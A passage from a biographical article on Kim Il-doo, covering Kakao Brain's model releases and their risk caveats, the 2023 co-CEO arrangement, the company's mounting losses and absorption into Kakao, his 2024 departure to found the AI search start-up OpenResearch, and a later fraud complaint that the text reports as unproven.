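None of Kim's quoted remarks on the model releases, from KoGPT to Honeybee, deals with misuse, bias, copyright or regulation. Most come from product announcements, where executives rarely raise such issues. Kim may have discussed risks inside the company or in the March 2023 briefing's question session, which the press barely covered. But nobody seems to have reported an argument from Kim that the benefits of publishing a model outweighed the dangers.

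Kakao Brain said in KoGPT's release notes that it had trained the model on text known to contain profanity and lewd, political and otherwise harsh language, and that KoGPT could therefore produce "socially unacceptable texts" without warning. Kim is KoGPT's first-named author, so this is the closest thing to a statement on risk with Kim's name attached, though the notes do not show who wrote it. The file also contains a request to report offensive output, but it is marked as a comment and so hidden from ordinary readers. The minDALL-E notes include a similar, visible request and a warning that people could craft prompts to produce unacceptable images.

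Kakao Brain acknowledged that no person had checked the images in COYO-700M, and that some could be disturbing despite the filters. It strongly recommended using the dataset only for research and advised against building commercial products on it without further cleaning, although the licence permits commercial use. The company made users fully responsible for any problems that inappropriate data caused, and left the discussion of bias to a paper "to be released soon".

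Kakao Brain's only statement on copyright was that each image and caption remained under its original licence, which leaves users to work out the rights to 747 million items. The dataset scores each image for how likely it is to carry a watermark, such as a stock photo agency's, and users can filter by that score. The company presented the score mainly as a way to pick better-looking training images.

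The company "highly recommended" that commercial users of Karlo add a strong safety filter to check its output, and it disclaimed responsibility for how people used the pictures. The recommendation was sensible, but someone who wanted to make harmful images could ignore it.

*Imagine and Command* (2023), an unsigned feature on Kakao's website, acknowledges that web pages with false information or outdated values are a problem for AI, and that human attempts to correct a model can introduce other biases. It also quotes Clint, identified only as the head of Kakao Brain's open research division, who thought that predictions of disappearing jobs needed checking and that AI would free people from repetitive work. Kim was chief executive at the time and nothing links the nickname to him, so there is no basis for crediting him with these opinions.

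## The 2023 change of leadership, the 2024 departure and OpenResearch

Kim ran Kakao Brain alone for a little over two years. On 9 June 2023 Kakao, the company's sole shareholder, appointed Kim Byung-hak, the head of Kakao's AI task force, as a second chief executive at an extraordinary shareholders' meeting. Kakao Brain announced the change on 12 June, and Kim Il-doo stayed on as co-CEO.

### How the co-CEOs divided the work

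Kim Il-doo kept advanced research and the building of large models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain Transitions to Co-CEO System to Strengthen AI Capabilities*. Kim Byung-hak took on "vertical" services, which are products for a single industry or kind of task, and fine-tuning, which means training existing models further on a narrower set of examples, such as insurance claims. The two would manage their businesses independently and coordinate on overall strategy. The announcement left it unclear who would run the chest X-ray project, a vertical service that Kakao Brain had started under Kim Il-doo.

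Kakao said it made the appointment because AI was changing quickly and it wanted to bring its AI capabilities together in Kakao Brain. It also wanted someone who could turn models into products, and Baek reported in The Korea Times that Kim Byung-hak had experience building successful business models. Kim Byung-hak had worked on search for over 20 years and had led Kakao's search and recommendation teams between 2013 and 2017. In February 2017, the month Kakao founded Kakao Brain, he took charge of Kakao's separate AI division, and he later became a senior vice president at Kakao Enterprise. Kakao had kept research and products mostly apart for six years, and his appointment put someone from the product side in joint charge of the research laboratory.

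The two chief executives' statements were quite different in tone. Kim Byung-hak hoped to create a new kind of business and make Kakao Brain a major player in the global AI market. Kim Il-doo recalled the laboratory's research since 2017 and said the two of them would consider its direction together. Neither man explained in his statement why Kakao Brain needed two chief executives.

At this stage Kakao seems to have wanted to add commercial experience rather than push Kim Il-doo out. He kept the large models, the most ambitious part of the laboratory's work, and Kakao put a lot more money into them the month after the change. The change could still be read as a demotion, because he lost sole control a month after Kakao had postponed KoGPT 2.0.

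### New funding and growing losses

On 13 July 2023 Kakao announced that it would buy 70 billion won (about 55 million dollars) of new shares in Kakao Brain. It planned to pay 40 billion won on 19 July and the other 30 billion on 19 October, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's All-Out AI Battle... Injecting 170 Billion KRW into Brain and Enterprise*. Kakao Brain was due to unveil KoGPT 2.0 in the third quarter and hoped to launch KoChatGPT, a chatbot based on it, by the end of the year.

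Kakao Enterprise borrowed 100 billion won on the same day, at 7.36% interest, and told its staff that it was starting a voluntary retirement programme. Kakao was cutting back this AI subsidiary while still funding the growth of Kakao Brain, which received its money as share capital, with no interest to pay.

The 70 billion won didn't cover that year's loss. Kakao Brain had a net loss of 76.4 billion won in 2023, up from 31.8 billion in 2022 and about 10.7 billion in 2020, the year before Kim became chief executive, as The Asia Business Daily reported from regulatory filings in July 2024. The 2023 loss was almost four times the 20 billion won with which Kakao had founded the laboratory, and works out at about 6.4 billion won a month. At that rate, 70 billion won would last 11 months. (This is only a rough guide to how quickly the money went, because a net loss can include accounting charges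 that use no cash.)

Losses alone don't show that Kim Il-doo managed the laboratory badly. Kakao Brain existed to do research, and The Asia Business Daily acknowledged that this made profits difficult. Large models are also expensive to train, as Kakao knew when it bought the new shares. The harder problem was that, despite the spending, KoGPT 2.0, the model Kakao was waiting for, was still unreleased when the newspaper published the figures. The newspaper didn't break down the costs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from Kim Il-doo's research and how much from the services under Kim Byung-hak.

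Kakao bought another 36 billion won of Kakao Brain's shares in April 2024 to fund the company's operations. The Asia Business Daily put Kakao's total investment in Kakao Brain at 230 billion won. If that total includes the last two share purchases, Kakao provided 46% of it between July 2023 and April 2024.

### Kakao takes over the laboratory's work

On 2 May 2024, weeks after the April payment, Kakao's board decided to take over Kakao Brain's language and image models. Kakao expected to complete the transfer and combine the two organisations by June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao and Kakao Brain Merge Organizations to Accelerate AI Development*. Jung Shin-ah, by then Kakao's chief executive, said that AI had passed the stage of proving the technology and that practical use now mattered most. She said that combining Kakao Brain's models with Kakao's knowledge of its users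 would get services out sooner.

In June 2023 Kakao had planned to gather its AI work inside Kakao Brain, but eleven months later it was moving that work to headquarters. The part of the business that Kakao took over had liabilities about 3.6 billion won greater than its assets, according to The Asia Business Daily. The transferred business included an AI profile picture service based on Karlo, which Kakao had already said it would close.

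Kakao's technical aims were changing too. In 2023, building large foundation models (general models adaptable to many uses) was one of Kakao Brain's two main goals. Under the May 2024 plan, Kakao Brain's staff would keep improving their existing models, but Kakao now emphasised lightweight language models for everyday services. By July, The Asia Business Daily was reporting that Kakao would prioritise services that ran on other companies' large language models. This left much less need for the work Kim Il-doo had kept in 2023.

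In June 2024 Kakao set up a new AI unit, Kanana, with two branches. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Dedicated Team 'Kanana'* reported on 11 June that Lee Sang-ho, previously Kakao's chief AI officer, led Kanana X, which developed services. Kim Byung-hak, the co-CEO who had joined Kakao Brain to find commercial uses for its models, led Kanana Alpha, which developed Kakao's models. The reports on Kanana did not mention a role for Kim Il-doo.

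It is unclear whether Kim Byung-hak was still co-CEO of Kakao Brain at this point. The June report said both branch heads were giving up their previous posts, but the July article on Kakao Brain's losses described Kim Byung-hak as holding both jobs. Either way, someone else had taken over Kim Il-doo's part of the 2023 arrangement.

### Why Kim resigned

Kim left on 19 June 2024, eight days after the news about Kanana. Two days later, The Asia Business Daily reported his resignation and said some of Kakao Brain's developers were leaving too. It gave two explanations, both from unnamed sources.

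Industry insiders blamed Kakao's frequent changes of strategy. They thought each new leadership had brought more changes, and that the subsidiaries had lost autonomy as headquarters took control. As evidence, the newspaper counted five changes of chief executive in three years. It must have meant Kakao itself, since the only change at the top of Kakao Brain in that time was Kim Byung-hak's arrival.

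The other explanation came from a company official, who understood that Kim had "resigned to start his own business". This fits what Kim did next. He founded OpenResearch in July and announced 10 billion won of investment on 12 September, less than three months after leaving. Kim had probably started planning the company before he resigned, although investors can move quickly for a well-known founder.

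These explanations are compatible. The official said where Kim was going, but not why he wanted to leave or why he left in June. The insiders' account fits the dates well, because Kakao had just taken over the models Kim was responsible for and put Kim Byung-hak in charge of developing them. Even a chief executive with no interest in start-ups might have left after that. But the insiders may have known no more about Kim's motives than anyone who read the announcements, and Kim himself does not seem to have publicly explained why he left.

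Kim Kwang-seop, the chief technology officer, who had worked with Kim Il-doo on KoGPT and Karlo, left in 2023 to found an AI start-up. Kakao had not yet absorbed the laboratory, so the absorption can't have been the only reason senior staff were leaving. After ChatGPT, engineers who had built large models could also raise money unusually easily, which may have been reason enough to leave.

A case from another part of Kakao supports the insiders. In 2022 Nam Goong-hoon, then Kakao's chief executive, made a business called Open Link central to the company's growth plans, but the business lost momentum after he stepped down. When Kakao dismantled it in a later reorganisation, its head, Kwon Mi-jin, and several developers left to join a company Nam had founded. As at Kakao Brain, headquarters broke up a group and some of its members followed a former chief executive to a new company.

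Kim most likely left because he wanted to start a company and the reorganisation gave him little reason to wait. The evidence is circumstantial, and an interview with him could easily change this conclusion.

### OpenResearch and its first investors

OpenResearch set out to build an AI search service for knowledge workers, people whose jobs involve finding and weighing information. Its aim was an "AI expert accessible to everyone", according to Joo-Wan Kim's KED Global article *OpenResearch gets $7.5 mn seed round*. A seed round is a start-up's first substantial outside investment, usually made before it has much of a product to sell.

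LB Investment, Mirae Asset Capital and Mirae Asset Venture Investment led the round, and BonAngels Venture Partners also took part. The English version of The Asia Business Daily's *AI Search Startup 'OpenResearch' Secures 10 Billion KRW Seed Investment* garbles the list and calls one investor "Venture Capitalists".

Park Ji-hyung of LB Investment said the firm invested because market analysts expected generative AI to have an especially large effect on search, and because the team was very good at building models and engineering. In Wowtale, a start-up news site, Park said OpenResearch could develop a "copilot for search" for the global market. Park had just invested in the company, but the team's record supported the praise. One member, Baek Woon-hyuk, had overseen the development of KoGPT. He is evidently the Woonhyuk Baek who worked with Kim on the winning entry in the AutoCV competitions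 in 2019, so the two had been building AI systems together for at least five years.

The 10 billion won was a large sum for a company two months old, but it was only 13% of Kakao Brain's 2023 loss and would have covered less than seven weeks of losses at that rate. OpenResearch could hardly repeat Kakao Brain's programme of training one very large model after another. A search service was more realistic, since a company can build one around smaller models or models from other companies. The announcements don't show whether OpenResearch planned to do this or to train its own.

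### How its search was meant to differ

AI search services usually pass the user's question to a search engine, then give the text of some of the highest-ranking pages to a language model, which writes an answer from it. This saves the user from opening each page, but the answer depends heavily on the ranking. If the best source ranks fortieth and the service uses only the first ten pages, the model never receives it.

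OpenResearch presented this as the main weakness of its rivals. It promised more refined answers and full reports in near real time. It also wanted to spare people the repetitive parts of a web search, such as rewording a query several times and comparing what different sites say. Ideally, its service would do all this from one question.

The difficulty is doing it quickly. A hundred pages of 2,000 words each give a model 200,000 words to read. A service can split the reading among several copies of a model to save time, but it still has to pay for the computing. It could also use a small, cheap model to discard poor pages before a better model reads the rest. OpenResearch attributed its advantage to its own models and algorithms, according to The Asia Business Daily and Wowtale, but neither article explained how they worked or included test results. All three reports on the funding describe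 the product in nearly the same words, which probably came from the company's announcement, so they don't confirm one another.

Kim planned to start a closed beta test for invited users by the end of 2024. He said the investment would help the company sell a search service that let anyone "instantly obtain expert-level answers".

### What is known since 2024

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Google says new Korean AI Mode will upend nation's search ecosystem* (10 September 2025) named OpenResearch and Liner, another start-up, as Korean companies competing on speed and accuracy. The article gave no figures for either company. It is unclear when OpenResearch's search service, oo.ai, opened to the public, how many people use it, or whether the company has raised more money since the seed round.

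Competition had become much harder by then. Naver, South Korea's main search company, had introduced AI summaries in March 2025 and was planning a separate tab for AI results. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could also search the web. Google had just made its AI Mode available in Korean. AI Mode uses a technique called query fan-out, which splits a question into subtopics and searches for them all at once. This draws on several rankings instead of one, so it addresses much the same weakness that OpenResearch had pointed to a year earlier.

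Google's version, a free service from a much larger company, also appeared to work well. In a Washington Post test with American librarians in August 2025, AI Mode gave the most accurate answers of the nine AI services compared, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The Korean newspaper did not list OpenResearch among them, so the test doesn't show how good Kim's product was.

Kim was still OpenResearch's chief executive when it announced the seed round in September 2024. No later report seems to confirm his position there.

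On 16 September 2026 Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, reported that a criminal complaint had accused Kim of fraud. The complaint alleges that he misused investors' money while founding an AI search start-up, a description that fits OpenResearch. Police in Seocho, a district of Seoul, handled the case between November 2025 and July 2026. The allegation is unproven, and it is unclear what the police concluded or how Kim has responded.
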